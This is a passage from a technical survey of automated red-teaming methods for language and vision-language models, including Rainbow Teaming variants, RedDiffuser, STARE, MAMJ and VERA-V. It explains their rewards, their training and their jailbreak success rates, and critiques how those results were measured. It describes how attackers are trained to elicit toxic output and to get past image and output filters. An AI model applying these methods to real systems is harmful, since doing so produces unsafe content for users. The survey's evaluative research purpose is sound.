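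Some of this advantage may come from the judge. The search maximised the score of one Llama Guard model, and a larger Llama Guard model then counted the successes. When Samvelyan and colleagues tried replacing their comparisons with Llama Guard scores, success rose as measured by Llama Guard but fell as measured by GPT-4, and the archive almost stopped changing once the scores reached their maximum. The weak baseline is another reason for caution, since Dang and colleagues ran 1,000 iterations with a 3-billion-parameter mutator, while the original study ran 2,000 with a 70-billion-parameter one.

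### Training a specialist for each group of styles

*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* combines the grid with the trained attackers of the previous section. Four small attackers, all versions of GPT-2, divide eleven attack styles among them. The program asks an attacker for a particular risk category and style, and the reward is a product of three probabilities:

reward = P(response is unsafe) × P(response fits the risk category) × P(prompt fits the style)

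An attacker earns little reward for eliciting a harmful response of the wrong kind. Every 400 steps, the program reassigns the styles, giving each attacker the ones it produces most often. It trains the attackers as GFlowNets, partly on old attacks from a grid that holds several per cell.

In this study, Llama Guard 3 assigns each attack a risk category after it is generated, and GPT-4.1 assigns it a style. These labels place the attack in one of 154 cells on a 14-by-11 grid. Across three targets, the specialists filled 96 to 98 per cent of the cells, a single GFlowNet attacker filled 74 to 80 per cent, and Rainbow Teaming filled 40, 66 and 46 per cent. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Rainbow Teaming, which started from raw benchmark prompts, while the specialists started from prompts that PAIR had already improved. But the low coverage also suggests that many prompts in a Rainbow Teaming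 grid do not have the style or risk category assigned to their cell.

The study's other measure, the QD-score, adds up the probability of an unsafe response over all filled cells. On Llama 3.1 8B, the specialists scored 102.2 and the single GFlowNet scored 80.2. Both scores average about 0.7 per filled cell, so the specialists reached more types of attack, but their attacks were no stronger on average.

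### Searching over named strategies

*Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) represents each attack as a short record that names a strategy, an encoding (a way of disguising the letters) and a persona. A program assembles the prompt from templates and mutates the attack by swapping one of the named parts, rather than having a model rewrite the prompt freely. A safety team can therefore see which combination worked. For instance, hypothetical framing combined with a simple cipher worked against GPT-4o-mini, while no attack clearly succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

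The grid had six strategies, six encodings and six bands of prompt length, but the search filled only 36 of the 216 cells. MAP-Elites puts any attack into an empty cell, even one that the target refused, so a cell stayed empty only if the search never produced a prompt for it. Some cells may have been impossible to fill, because every template contained the same generic request and prompt length could not vary much.

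The judge looked for refusal phrases, so it could not easily tell a harmful response from a harmless one that didn't refuse. Mitra's follow-up, *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026), uses a model as judge and applies the search to four generations of Google's Gemma models, with harm category replacing length as an axis. The first version counted every response that was not a refusal as a success. The corrected version also requires harmful content, and by that standard the original figures were two to three times too high, or 6 to 16 times too high for attacks replayed on a different generation.

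The corrected success rates were 19.0 per cent against Gemma 2, 33.7 per cent against Gemma 3 and 12.3 per cent against Gemma 4. Gemma 3 was the first of the family to accept images, and Mitra suggests that adding vision may have disturbed its text refusals. The evidence for this is weak, because there were only three runs per model and Gemma 4, which also accepts images, had the lowest success rate.

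### Groups without a preset grid

In *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, Shelar and Desell (2026) do not use named categories. Their program groups similar prompts into "species" during the search and uses these species to choose parent prompts for new ones. This removes the grid's axes, but someone still has to define similarity between prompts.

They measured similarity in two ways, by comparing embeddings and by asking a language model whether two prompts imply each other. They tried each measure with two ways of grouping prompts into species. One groups prompts by their closeness to the species' best member. The other links chains of neighbours, so two dissimilar prompts can share a species if a series of intermediate prompts connects them.

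On 3,139 prompts, embeddings with chains produced 167 species, and 1.7 per cent of the members were off-topic for their species. Implication with chains produced 10 species, one of which held 96 per cent of the grouped prompts, and 80.6 per cent of members were off-topic.

In live searches of 2,000 attempts each, both chain versions reached a median fitness of 0.80 among their top 50 prompts, compared with 0.60 for a search without species. The chain version with a median of 55 species spread its best species over many topics, while the other, with a median of 2, found many variants of a few starting prompts. Fitness or the number of species alone is not enough to detect that difference. The top prompts also grew more alike during the search in every version, so forming species did not prevent this.

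### From text models to image generators

The same search can be used on a target that produces pictures. Nguyen and Luong did this in a short conference paper, *Diversifying Adversarial Attacks on Text-to-image Generation* (2025). *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (Anne, Turati and colleagues, 2026) describes their method as using MAP-Elites to map the possible attacks on a text-to-image model. The grid and the rule for replacing attacks do not depend on what the target produces, but the fitness measure must assess a picture.

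Anne and colleagues point out that this work, like Rainbow Teaming and its successors, searches only for attacks and keeps the target fixed. The resulting map of attacks can quickly go out of date. When Mitra replayed attacks from one Gemma generation on the others, only 1.4 to 7.9 per cent elicited harmful content.

### The argument about preset axes

If the mutator follows its instructions, a full grid contains an attack for every combination of risk and style that the testers listed, which guards against mode collapse. The testers can also see from the grid which combinations still lack a strong attack.

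The grid cannot reveal a weakness that none of its axes describes. Rainbow Teaming's ten styles are all ways of wording a request, so the grid has no cell for a flaw that appears only when part of the request is in a picture. Papers on quality-diversity call the share of filled cells "coverage", but a hundred filled cells do not imply a hundred weaknesses, because a filled cell may not contain a working attack and the testers chose the categories themselves.

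Samvelyan and colleagues accept that fixing the axes in advance is a limitation. They propose finding categories automatically in future work and note that testers can add more features or categories in the meantime. However, a third axis with ten values turns 100 cells into 1,000, and somebody still has to think of the axis. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* describes its categories as one practical choice among several that would fit the same algorithm. The study also relabelled the styles with a different model, and the specialists kept their lead. This shows that the result does not depend on which model applies the labels, but not that the labels are the right ones. The researchers leave a systematic comparison of category schemes to future work.

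Even along the chosen axes, a low success rate in a cell is poor evidence of safety. In Mitra's three runs against Gemma 4, the success rate for copyright attacks was 2.8, 69.4 and 2.8 per cent. A tester who had made only the first or last run would have concluded that the model resisted such attacks.

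## RedDiffuser and MAMJ: reinforcement learning for attacks that include images

The developer of an attack that includes a picture can train the model that writes the text, the model that draws the picture, or both. RedDiffuser trains the image generator, while MAMJ leaves it unchanged and trains the model that writes text for it. Both build on earlier systems that combined text with generated pictures.

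*Arondight* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2024) adapted the novelty-rewarded text attacker to VLMs. GPT-4's image tool drew ten harmful pictures for each of 14 categories of prohibited request, and a language model trained by reinforcement learning wrote the text. The reward kept the entropy bonus and novelty terms from text-only work and added the cosine similarity between embeddings of the picture and the text, to keep the two on the same subject. The system then paired pictures and texts at random. With one query per pair, the attacks succeeded 84.5 per cent of the time against GPT-4 and 56.4 per cent against Qwen-VL, compared with 33.5 and 26.9 per cent for text jailbreaks from earlier papers. Against GPT-4, the success rate was about 95 per cent for the five mildest categories, such as health and legal advice, and 66 per cent for the five most serious.

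*IDEATOR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used an attacker that needs no training. It gave the VLM MiniGPT-4 an attack goal and had it write a text prompt and an image description, which Stable Diffusion 3 turned into an image. After each reply from the target, the attacker analysed what went wrong and revised both the prompt and the description. It ran several separate sequences of these attempts for each goal. The target was also MiniGPT-4, and people checked its responses to 100 goals. A single attempt succeeded on 45 per cent of goals, only 10 percentage points more than asking directly. Seven sequences of three rounds, or up to 21 attempts per goal, succeeded on 94 per cent. The same text-image pairs succeeded 75 to 88 per cent of the time on three other VLMs. With stronger models as attackers, the method also produced a benchmark. Its harder attacks succeeded 46.3 per cent of the time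 on GPT-4o and 19.7 per cent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### RedDiffuser: training the image generator

*RedDiffuser* (Wang and Ma, 2026) keeps the text of each attack fixed and trains the model that generates the image. The target model receives the image and the beginning of a toxic sentence, and is asked to continue the sentence. The request is not openly harmful, and the test is whether the image makes a toxic continuation more likely. The method first appeared in 2025, and Wang and Ma presented it at the ACM Multimedia conference in November 2026.

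The sentences are 1,199 difficult cases from RealToxicityPrompts, a standard collection of sentence openings. A classifier called Detoxify scores each continuation from 0 to 1 on six attributes, such as insult and threat. A continuation counts as toxic if any score exceeds 0.5.

The system first searches for a good image description. Gemini 1.5 Pro, with its safety settings off, writes a description, Stable Diffusion 1.5 generates an image from it, and the target, LLaVA-1.5-7B, continues the sentence. If the toxicity score rises, the system keeps the description and Gemini writes another. The search stops at the first description that doesn't raise the score.

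The system then trains Stable Diffusion itself. This is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes some of it at each of many steps until a picture remains. Reinforcement learning treats each step as an action. The reward arrives only when the picture is complete, and training makes the steps that led to a high-scoring picture more likely. This requires the image generator's weights, but only answers from the target. The reward is

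R = R_tox + λ · R_align

R_tox is the average of the six Detoxify scores. To calculate R_align, the system has the target describe the picture and compares that description with the original one using BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. This term discourages pictures that drift away from their descriptions, and λ sets its weight. With λ = 0.1, a picture that scores 0.30 for toxicity and 0.80 for alignment gets a total reward of 0.38. A picture that scores 0.33 and 0.40 gets 0.37, which is lower despite its higher toxicity score because it matches its description less closely.

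Wang and Ma trained on 132 sentences, tested on those and the other 1,067, and tried four values of λ from 0 to 0.2. The table gives the share of continuations that Detoxify rated toxic.

| Picture shown with the text | Training sentences | Other sentences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0% | 70.5% |
| Ordinary generator, single description | 55.7% | 76.6% |
| Ordinary generator, description found by search | 64.1% | 77.6% |
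| Trained generator, range over four values of λ | 61.8–68.7% | 78.3–79.5% |

At best, the trained generator beat text alone by 10.7 percentage points on the training sentences and 8.9 on the others. Only part of that gain comes from training. On the training sentences, three of the four values of λ did worse than the search alone, and the best value beat it by only about six sentences. On the other sentences, an ordinary picture added about 6 points, the search added 1, and training added at most 2 more. The best results also held when scored with the Perspective API, a Google toxicity classifier not used in training, so the gain is probably not just due to a quirk of Detoxify.

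The attacks also transferred to two models not used in training. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, the share of toxic responses rose from 76.2 per cent with text alone to 81.3 per cent with the attack images added. On Llama 3.2 11B Vision, it rose from 15.0 to 41.9 per cent. The low text-only rate on Llama fits the earlier argument that its frozen language-model weights preserve its text refusals. But Wang and Ma's only comparison here was with text alone, so ordinary pictures might have worked nearly as well.

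In a further test, two filters blocked sexual or violent pictures before they reached LLaVA. Wang and Ma replaced descriptions whose pictures never passed and retrained the generator so that R_tox counted only for pictures that passed both filters. The share of pictures that passed rose from 54.1 to 94.5 per cent, and the overall share of toxic continuations from 38.3 to 69.4 per cent. If the overall figures count blocked pictures as failures, about 71 per cent of the pictures that passed drew a toxic continuation before the change and 73 per cent afterwards. The new version was therefore much better at passing the filters, but the pictures that passed were hardly more effective. The filters evidently do not detect whatever makes these pictures draw toxic continuations.

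### STARE: when the harmful content enters the picture

In *STARE*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of task to study at what point in image generation harmful content appears. Their system trains Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium together with a small model that rewords the starting sentence. For each sentence, it tries four rewordings and generates eight images from each.

Against a newer version of LLaVA, STARE produced toxic continuations 31.4 per cent of the time, compared with 5.2 per cent for text alone and 11.2 per cent for text with an ordinary picture. These rates are probably lower than RedDiffuser's because the test sentences were not limited to the difficult cases. The paper's headline result is a 68 per cent improvement in success rate, but this is relative to the 18.6 per cent scored by a system that never trains the image generator. The closest alternative, a version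 of STARE with the same access but a simpler reinforcement-learning method, scored 27.8 per cent, so the improvement over it was 3.5 percentage points. On GPT-5.4, which the training had not used, STARE scored 13.6 per cent, the simpler version 12.1 per cent and ordinary pictures 4.8 per cent.

A diffusion model generally settles the broad content of a picture in its early steps and the details in later ones. Mao and colleagues slightly disturbed the process at different steps and measured the effect on the toxicity of the continuation. With the ordinary generator, no group of steps had a much larger effect than the others. With the trained generator, early steps mattered most for threats and attacks on people's identity, and late steps mattered most for insults and obscenity.

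To check this, they cancelled the trained generator's updates during part of a 40-step run. Cancelling the updates in steps 1 to 15 reduced identity attacks by 62 per cent and threats by 58 per cent, but insults by only 2 per cent. Cancelling them in steps 21 to 40 reduced insults by 35 per cent, but identity attacks and threats by only 4 per cent each. Obscenity fits the pattern less well. Mao and colleagues attribute it to the late steps, where cancelling updates reduced it by 33 per cent, but cancelling them in the early steps also reduced it by 25 per cent.

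They suggest that defenders could intervene at the steps where each kind of harm appears, though they studied this timing in only one image generator. A company could do this in an image generator it runs, but that would not protect a VLM from images made elsewhere.

### MAMJ: improving the attacker's instructions

Cui, Pang and colleagues (2026) present Meta-Adaptive Multimodal Jailbreaking (MAMJ) in *Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker*. They point out that IDEATOR starts over with each goal and always follows the same handwritten instructions. MAMJ learns from many goals, first by rewriting the attacker's instructions and then by training its weights.

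The attacker is a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that writes an image description and an accompanying text for each goal. The image generator Z-Image draws the description, and GPT-4o, the target during training, receives the picture and text. GPT-4o also scores the response from 1 to 5, with 4 or 5 counting as a success. Cui and colleagues left Z-Image untrained because most of the failures they inspected came from refusals by the target rather than bad drawings. They did not test whether training it would help.

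To improve the attacker's instructions, the system runs the attacker on three goals at a time. A critic model explains each failure separately. The same model, given a different prompt, then reads all the explanations and rewrites the instructions. The system keeps the new version only if it succeeds more often than the old one on the same three goals. The system then tests a version it keeps on 26 more goals, two from each category of harm, and adds it to an archive.

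The system picks the next version to revise from this archive. The chance of picking a version is proportional to the number of test goals on which it has the best score so far, including ties. If version A has the best score on 16 goals and version B on 4, the system picks A 80 per cent of the time and B 20 per cent, even if B's average is poor. This keeps unusual instructions available during the search, but at the end the system keeps only the version with the highest average. The results varied between searches, so Cui and colleagues ran seven and used the best instructions from any of them.

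### Training the weights with group-relative advantage

With the instructions fixed, MAMJ trains the attacker's weights using Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that STARE also uses. The attacker makes several attempts at the same goal, four in this case, and the method compares each attempt with the group. The group-relative advantage of attempt i is

A_i = (r_i − μ) / (σ + ε)

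where r_i is its reward, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The reward is the judge's score minus 1, divided by 4, so it runs from 0 to 1. An attempt that lacks a required part, such as the image description, gets 0.

Suppose four attempts at one goal score 5, 4, 2 and 1. The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.395.

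| Attempt | Judge's score | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.00 | +1.26 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.75 | +0.63 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.25 | −0.63 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.00 | −1.26 |

Training makes the words of attempts 1 and 2 more likely and those of attempts 3 and 4 less likely, with larger changes for larger advantages. These words include the reasoning that the attacker writes before the attack. When Cui and colleagues left the reasoning out of the calculation, the final success rate fell from 82.0 to 73.5 per cent.

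An attempt's advantage depends only on how its score compares with those of other attempts at the same goal. If four attempts at a harder goal scored 2, 1, 1 and 1, the best attempt would still have failed, but its advantage would be +1.73, higher than that of the complete success in the table. The attacker can therefore learn from small improvements on hard goals. If all four attempts score the same, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from that goal.

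Comparing attempts across different goals would make this signal less clear, because every attempt at an easy goal would look good. In tests, calculating the mean and standard deviation over the whole batch of goals gave a success rate of 76.8 per cent, and subtracting a running average of past rewards gave 72.4 per cent. The full method also limits how far each update can change the attacker and applies a KL penalty.

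### How well MAMJ works

Cui and colleagues tested MAMJ on MM-SafetyBench, a set of 1,680 harmful requests in 13 categories. They ran IDEATOR with the same attacker model and image generator. The table shows the share of requests on which each system succeeded, with and without added defences.

| Target | IDEATOR, three rounds | MAMJ, two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.9% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 56.7% | 79.3% |
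| Seed 2.0 | 62.9% | 83.0% |
| GPT-4o with AdaShield (safety instructions) | 48.0% | 52.7% |
| GPT-4o with VLMGuard-R1 (safety instructions) | 42.7% | 49.2% |
| GPT-4o with Llama Guard 4 (output filter) | 41.1% | 54.2% |
| GPT-4o with LlavaGuard (output filter) | 49.6% | 64.2% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly lower rates for MAMJ on the three undefended models: 81.0, 78.9 and 82.3 per cent.

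MAMJ's attacker was trained only against undefended GPT-4o, so the other rows show how well it transfers to other models and to defences. It did nearly as well on Gemini and slightly better on Seed. This transfer differs from RedDiffuser's because the trained attacker writes new attacks for each model instead of reusing old ones. The defences reduced its success rate by 18 to 33 percentage points. Further training against a defence might recover some of that loss, but Cui and colleagues did not try it.

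The comparison probably overstates MAMJ's lead. IDEATOR had three rounds per goal, compared with up to 21 attempts in its developers' main test. MAMJ also trained on 1,072 goals produced by the benchmark's own procedure, with only near-copies of the test goals removed. On SafeBench, a different benchmark for which MAMJ had no extra training, MAMJ succeeded against GPT-4o on 87.8 per cent of goals and IDEATOR on 79.0 per cent. MAMJ's lead on GPT-4o was about 9 percentage points there, down from 20 in the first comparison.

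Using GPT-4o as both target and judge could also inflate the result, since the attacker might learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Cui and colleagues therefore had Seed 2.0 score the same GPT-4o responses, and MAMJ's success rate barely changed, at 81.1 per cent. Quirks in GPT-4o's judgement are therefore unlikely to explain the result, but this check does not test the scoring guide, which both judges used.

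Both stages of training raised the attacker's success rate. The untrained attacker with generic instructions succeeded 35.4 per cent of the time. Better instructions alone raised this to 68.7 per cent, weight training alone raised it to 63.2 per cent, and the two together raised it to 82.0 per cent. The seven searches for better instructions used about a seventh as much computation as the weight training, so a tester with limited computation could get most of the improvement without training the model's weights. In both stages, generating the images took nearly all the computation.

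### Whether the attacks are varied

Arondight is the only one of these systems that directly rewards variety. Its success rates do not show whether the reward made its attacks more varied, because a repetitive attacker could have scored just as high. The comparison with older text jailbreaks both changes the text and adds images, so it cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

IDEATOR has no training objective and gets variety by running separate sequences. Wang and colleagues illustrate this variety with sample pictures, but their main results do not include a diversity score. Their success rates are only weak evidence of how varied the attacks are. If each of seven single attempts had an independent 45 per cent chance on every goal, at least one would succeed on about 98 per cent of goals, but the actual figure was 85 per cent. Either some goals were much harder than others or the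 sequences often repeated the same ideas, and the success rates alone do not show which.

RedDiffuser does not reward or measure diversity. Its alignment term ties the pictures to varied descriptions, so they probably still show different subjects, but the generator could give them all the same menacing style. STARE adds random noise to its rewordings and drawing steps so that training explores more options, but its reward has no term for keeping the results different. Its main results cover toxicity and how well pictures match their prompts.

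MAMJ's archive keeps different instructions during the search, but the attacker ends up with only one set of instructions. The weight training that follows has no diversity reward, so two attempts with the same score get the same advantage whether they use the same trick or different ones. The KL penalty may preserve some variety.

Cui and colleagues do not measure the attacks' diversity, but they report that the attacker's entropy, the randomness of its word choices, fell steadily during training. They interpret this as stable specialisation. The attacks may also have narrowed, as often happens when only success earns a reward, or the attacker may have become more consistent in its format and reasoning. MAMJ's success across 13 categories and three models does not establish that its attacks are diverse, because one flexible strategy could work for all of them. Its 82 per cent success rate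 shows that GPT-4o is vulnerable on most of the goals, but does not measure how many separate weaknesses a developer would have to fix.

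## VERA-V: learning a distribution over paired text and image prompts

Unlike MAMJ, VERA-V rewards variety in its training objective. Liao, Lochab and Zhang presented *VERA-V* at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. They treat the text-image pairs that succeed against a target as samples from an unknown probability distribution, and train a small attacker to approximate that distribution. A tester can then draw many attacks from the attacker without a new search for each.

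The attacker is the language model Vicuna-7B with a small set of added weights, and training changes only those weights. For a given harmful behaviour, the attacker writes two linked prompts, one for text and one for an image, and the system renders both into one composite picture. VERA-V trains a separate attacker for each behaviour, starting each time from the same untrained model.

### The evidence lower bound

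Let x stand for a pair of prompts. The attacker should match P(x | success), the probability of each pair given that it succeeds. By Bayes' rule,

P(x | success) = P(success | x) · P(x) / P(success)

P(x) is the prior, the probability of the pair before anyone knows whether it works. The derivation comes from *VERA* (Lochab, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a text-only predecessor whose prior is the attacker as it was before training. P(success), known as the evidence, is the chance that a pair drawn from the prior succeeds. Calculating it exactly would mean trying every possible pair.

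Variational inference, a standard statistical technique, avoids that calculation. It adjusts the attacker's distribution, q, to maximise

L = E[ log P(success | x) + log P(x) − log q(x) ]

where E is the average over the pairs that the attacker writes. L equals the log of the evidence minus the KL divergence between q and the distribution it should match. A KL divergence is never negative, so L can never exceed the log of the evidence, and statisticians call it the evidence lower bound. The evidence is a fixed number, so raising L always brings q closer to the right distribution.

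The first term rewards successful attacks. An outside tester can't see the target's probabilities, so the system has a judge score one response from 0 to 1 and uses that score instead. Lochab and colleagues measured how much the score varied across ten responses to the same prompt and found an average standard deviation of about 0.11. One response therefore gives a fair estimate of the judge's typical score for a prompt, but this doesn't show whether the judge's scores are accurate.

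The second term rewards pairs that the untrained attacker would be likely to write, as the fluency factor of Lee and colleagues does. The third rewards variety, using the same entropy bonus as Hong and colleagues.

Suppose again that attack families A, B and C succeed 90, 80 and 30 per cent of the time, and that the untrained attacker mostly writes attacks from C.

| Family | Success rate | Share before training | Product | Ideal share |
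|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 10% | 0.09 | 18% |
| B | 0.8 | 30% | 0.24 | 47% |
| C | 0.3 | 60% | 0.18 | 35% |

The products add up to 0.51, the evidence, and dividing each product by 0.51 gives the ideal share. An attacker with these shares has L = log 0.51, or −0.67. One that wrote only B would have L = log 0.24, or −1.43, so keeping all three in these shares gives a higher L.

In practice, *VERA-V* gives the second and third terms together a weight of 0.4, so success counts for more. The ideal solution then raises each success rate to the power 1/0.4, or 2.5. B's share rises to 62 per cent and C's falls to 11 per cent, but every family keeps some share.

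### Learning from failed attempts

The system can't calculate how a change in the attacker's weights would affect the target's response. It therefore uses REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning method from 1992 that needs only scores. If f(x) is the expression inside the brackets of L, the gradient, which is the direction in which to change the weights, is approximately

(1/N) · Σ f(xᵢ) · ∇ log q(xᵢ)

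for a batch of N pairs. The factor ∇ log q(xᵢ) is the change that would make pair i more likely, and f(xᵢ) sets its size and sign.

At the first step, the attacker is identical to the prior, so the second and third terms cancel and f is the log of the judge's score. A pair that scores 0.4 has f = −0.92, and one that scores 0.01 has f = −4.61. The update lowers the probability of both, but pushes five times as strongly on the second. Adding the same constant to every f would leave the average gradient unchanged, so only the difference between the two pairs' values matters.

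Like MAMJ, *VERA-V* learns almost nothing when every attempt gets the same low score. This problem, which Lochab and colleagues list as a limitation, is worst against the best-defended targets. Small batches also make the gradient noisy. In a test with 40 total attempts per behaviour, *VERA-V* succeeded on 36 per cent of behaviours with batches of two, 72 per cent with four and 80 per cent with eight.

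By default, VERA-V runs at most five batches of eight text-image pairs. Training stops as soon as any pair in a batch passes the judge's threshold, and the system returns the best pair. Lochab and colleagues found that stopping early kept the attacker from degenerating through over-optimisation. But it also means every update comes from a batch in which all the pairs failed, so the attacker only learns which failures came closer. If one of the first eight pairs works, the system records a success without having trained the attacker.

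### Success rates

Liao and colleagues tested *VERA-V* on 200 behaviours from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and on 100 instructions from another collection, HADES. They compared it with three earlier attacks on VLMs: FigStep, CS-DJ and a method also named HADES. Two judges scored the responses, and the table gives each attack's success rate averaged over both judges.

| Target | HarmBench, best earlier attack | HarmBench, VERA-V | HADES set, best earlier attack | HADES set, VERA-V |
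|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 53.0% | 72.0% | 65.0% | 80.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 59.75% | 76.5% | 65.5% | 84.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.75% | 60.5% | 36.5% | 76.0% |
| GPT-4o | 14.0% | 67.75% | 21.0% | 73.5% |

VERA-V's lead is largest on GPT-4o, but the comparison is uneven because the earlier attacks make one fixed attempt at each behaviour, while VERA-V makes up to 40 and keeps the best. A fair comparison would have given CS-DJ more than one attempt. With eight independent attempts, it would reach about 70 per cent on GPT-4o, though real attempts are rarely independent.

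The best evidence that training works is a comparison with best-of-N sampling, in which the untrained attacker writes 40 pairs and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. On 50 behaviours against GPT-4o-mini, best-of-N sampling succeeded 8 per cent of the time and the full method 66 per cent. Both had the same maximum number of attempts, so extra attempts can't explain the difference. The attacker has had at most four updates when it writes the fifth batch, and these evidently change its behaviour a great deal.

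On easier targets, the untrained attacker may account for more of the success. In a similar comparison for the text-only method, Lochab and colleagues found that sampling alone succeeded 48.5 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent with training.

Using both prompts also helped. On 50 behaviours, *VERA-V* succeeded against Qwen2.5-VL 80 per cent of the time with both prompts, 66 per cent with the text prompt alone and 34 per cent when image prompts replaced the text prompt. Liao and colleagues attribute the gain to learning the two jointly. But they did not test an attacker that learned each prompt separately, and two separately written prompts about the same behaviour might also reinforce each other.

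### Uneven transfer

Liao and colleagues also took the attacks developed on each model and tried them on the other three.

| Developed on | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | – | 36.5% | 16.5% | 27.5% |
| InternVL3-8B | 57.0% | – | 19.0% | 32.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.0% | 66.0% | – | 43.0% |
| GPT-4o | 66.5% | 51.0% | 25.0% | – |

Attacks developed on the two OpenAI models worked on the smaller open models more than half the time, but attacks developed on the open models worked much less often on the OpenAI models. Liao and colleagues reason that an attacker has to find stronger attacks to succeed against a stronger model. Capability can't be the whole explanation, because attacks transferred better from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-4o than the reverse. Liao and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o-mini refuses more readily, which fits the pattern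 Samvelyan and colleagues saw with text attacks transferring from safer models to less safe ones.

The low figures matter more for testing. A tester who used only attacks developed on Qwen2.5-VL would find a success rate of 16.5 per cent against GPT-4o-mini, while training the attacker on GPT-4o-mini itself gives 60.5 per cent.

### Testing the claim of diversity

To measure variety, Liao and colleagues trained the attacker for five steps on each behaviour in a random set, froze it, and drew 100 pairs per behaviour. The success rate was 70 per cent, and Self-BLEU was 0.443 for the text prompts and 0.447 for the image prompts. They conclude that the learned distribution covers several separate clusters of successful attacks (modes) rather than one.

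A Self-BLEU of 0.44 is hard to interpret without another score for comparison, and *VERA-V* measures no other generator. It argues that a comparison is infeasible because earlier multimodal methods produce a single attack per behaviour or fill in a fixed template. However, *JPRO* (2025), which describes another multimodal generator, compares methods by counting how many attempts each one needs to find five attacks whose CLIP embeddings differ enough from each other.

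The untrained attacker would have been an even simpler comparison. A few updates changed its success rate greatly, so they may well have changed the variety of its prompts too, and measuring Self-BLEU before training would have shown whether variety rose or fell. The text-only study did compare VERA's Self-BLEU with that of two other generators, GPTFuzzer and AutoDAN, and VERA's prompts overlapped less. But both of those generators rewrite human-written templates, so their prompts are bound to share a lot of wording.

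*VERA-V* also reports that the prompts have a BLEU score of only about 0.0001 against the attacker's own instructions, and treats this as a sign of novel strategies. But length alone could produce such a score, because the instructions are much longer than the prompts. Standard BLEU penalises a text that is shorter than its reference, and one a tenth as long can score no more than 0.00012, even if every word is copied from the reference.

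Even a well-controlled Self-BLEU would measure only wording, and differently worded attacks can exploit the same flaw. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, Tevet and Berant (2020) had people write sets of replies that varied either in meaning or only in wording. One set of the second kind answers "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?" with five ways of saying "not much". Human ratings separated the two kinds of set much better than measures based on word sequences, the family that includes Self-BLEU.

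Such measures can even give a less varied set the higher score. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2025) gives an example with sentences about a couple, a dog and a park. Four near-paraphrases scored 0.593 for diversity (one minus Self-BLEU), while four sentences with more varied content scored 0.486. Over the whole dataset, these measures were reliable for well-written sentences and failed mainly on poor or nonsensical ones. VERA-V's low overlap is therefore some evidence of variety, but it can't establish how many kinds of weakness the attacks exploit. The overlap is also measured on the prompts rather than the finished images, and two differently worded descriptions can produce similar images.

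A more direct test is to sort the attacks by strategy. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) does this for text attackers, using GPT-4o to assign about 250 attacks to 35 tactics. It then calculates an effective number of strategies, 2^H, where H is the entropy of the tactics in bits. Attacks spread evenly over four tactics would score 4. An attacker trained alongside an adapting target scored 4.6, while one trained by itself scored 1.9. Liao and colleagues could have run the same test on their 100 samples.

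### How training can miss kinds of attack

The argument for VERA-V's diversity also rests on the objective, whose ideal solution keeps every successful kind of attack. But the attacker learns only from pairs it writes itself. Suppose it has stopped writing family C and uses A and B in the right proportions, 27 and 73 per cent. With equal weights on the three terms, f is −1.11 for every A and every B. Because f is the same for every sample, the average gradient is zero, even though L would be higher with C included.

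If C were merely rare, with a probability of one in a thousand, f for C would be about 5.2. One sample of C could then raise its probability again, because the update would strongly favour it. But the chance of drawing C at least once in 40 attempts is only about 4 per cent.

Soletskyi, Gabrié and Loureiro (2024), in *A theoretical perspective on mode collapse in variational inference*, found this kind of collapse in a much simpler setting. Their target distribution was two clouds of points, one holding a third of the probability and the other two thirds. A flexible model learned both clouds when they were close together, but could end up with only one when they were farther apart. Even a model made of exactly two clouds could collapse, depending on where it started. Distinct kinds of attack may also be far apart, with few successful prompts in between, though nobody has shown that language-model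 attackers follow the same dynamics.

Some models can't represent every mode. *Mode Collapse of Mean-Field Variational Inference* (Sheng, Wu and González-Sanz, 2025) proved that mode collapse occurs under certain conditions when a model treats all its variables as independent. A language model generates each word based on the earlier ones, so this result doesn't apply directly to VERA-V.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the ideal solution to an objective of this form keeps equally successful outputs in the same ratio as the starting model. If the untrained attacker writes one kind of attack a thousand times as often as another that works equally well, a perfectly trained attacker will too, and a tester who draws 100 samples will probably never see the rarer kind. Changing the weight on the KL penalty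 doesn't change this ratio. GX-Chen and colleagues propose giving extra reward to successful outputs that the starting model rarely produces, so that the ideal solution produces all successful outputs equally often.

The weight of the KL penalty affects how strongly the ideal solution favours the most successful attacks. *VERA-V* attributes the poorer results without the penalty to collapse onto narrow modes, but it did not measure diversity for this comparison, only the success rate, which was 62 per cent without the penalty and 80 per cent at the chosen weight. Greater diversity could explain the gain, because the search stops at the first success and eight different attempts are more likely to include one than eight similar ones.

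Repeated training may be a practical way to find more modes. *SEMA* (2026), which describes a multi-turn text attacker, reports that one trained attacker tends to settle on a fairly narrow style, but that separate training runs find noticeably different strategies. VERA-V already trains a new attacker for each behaviour, so a tester could train several for the same behaviour and pool their attacks, though this would take several times as many queries.

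## ARMs: an agent that combines known attacks and remembers what worked

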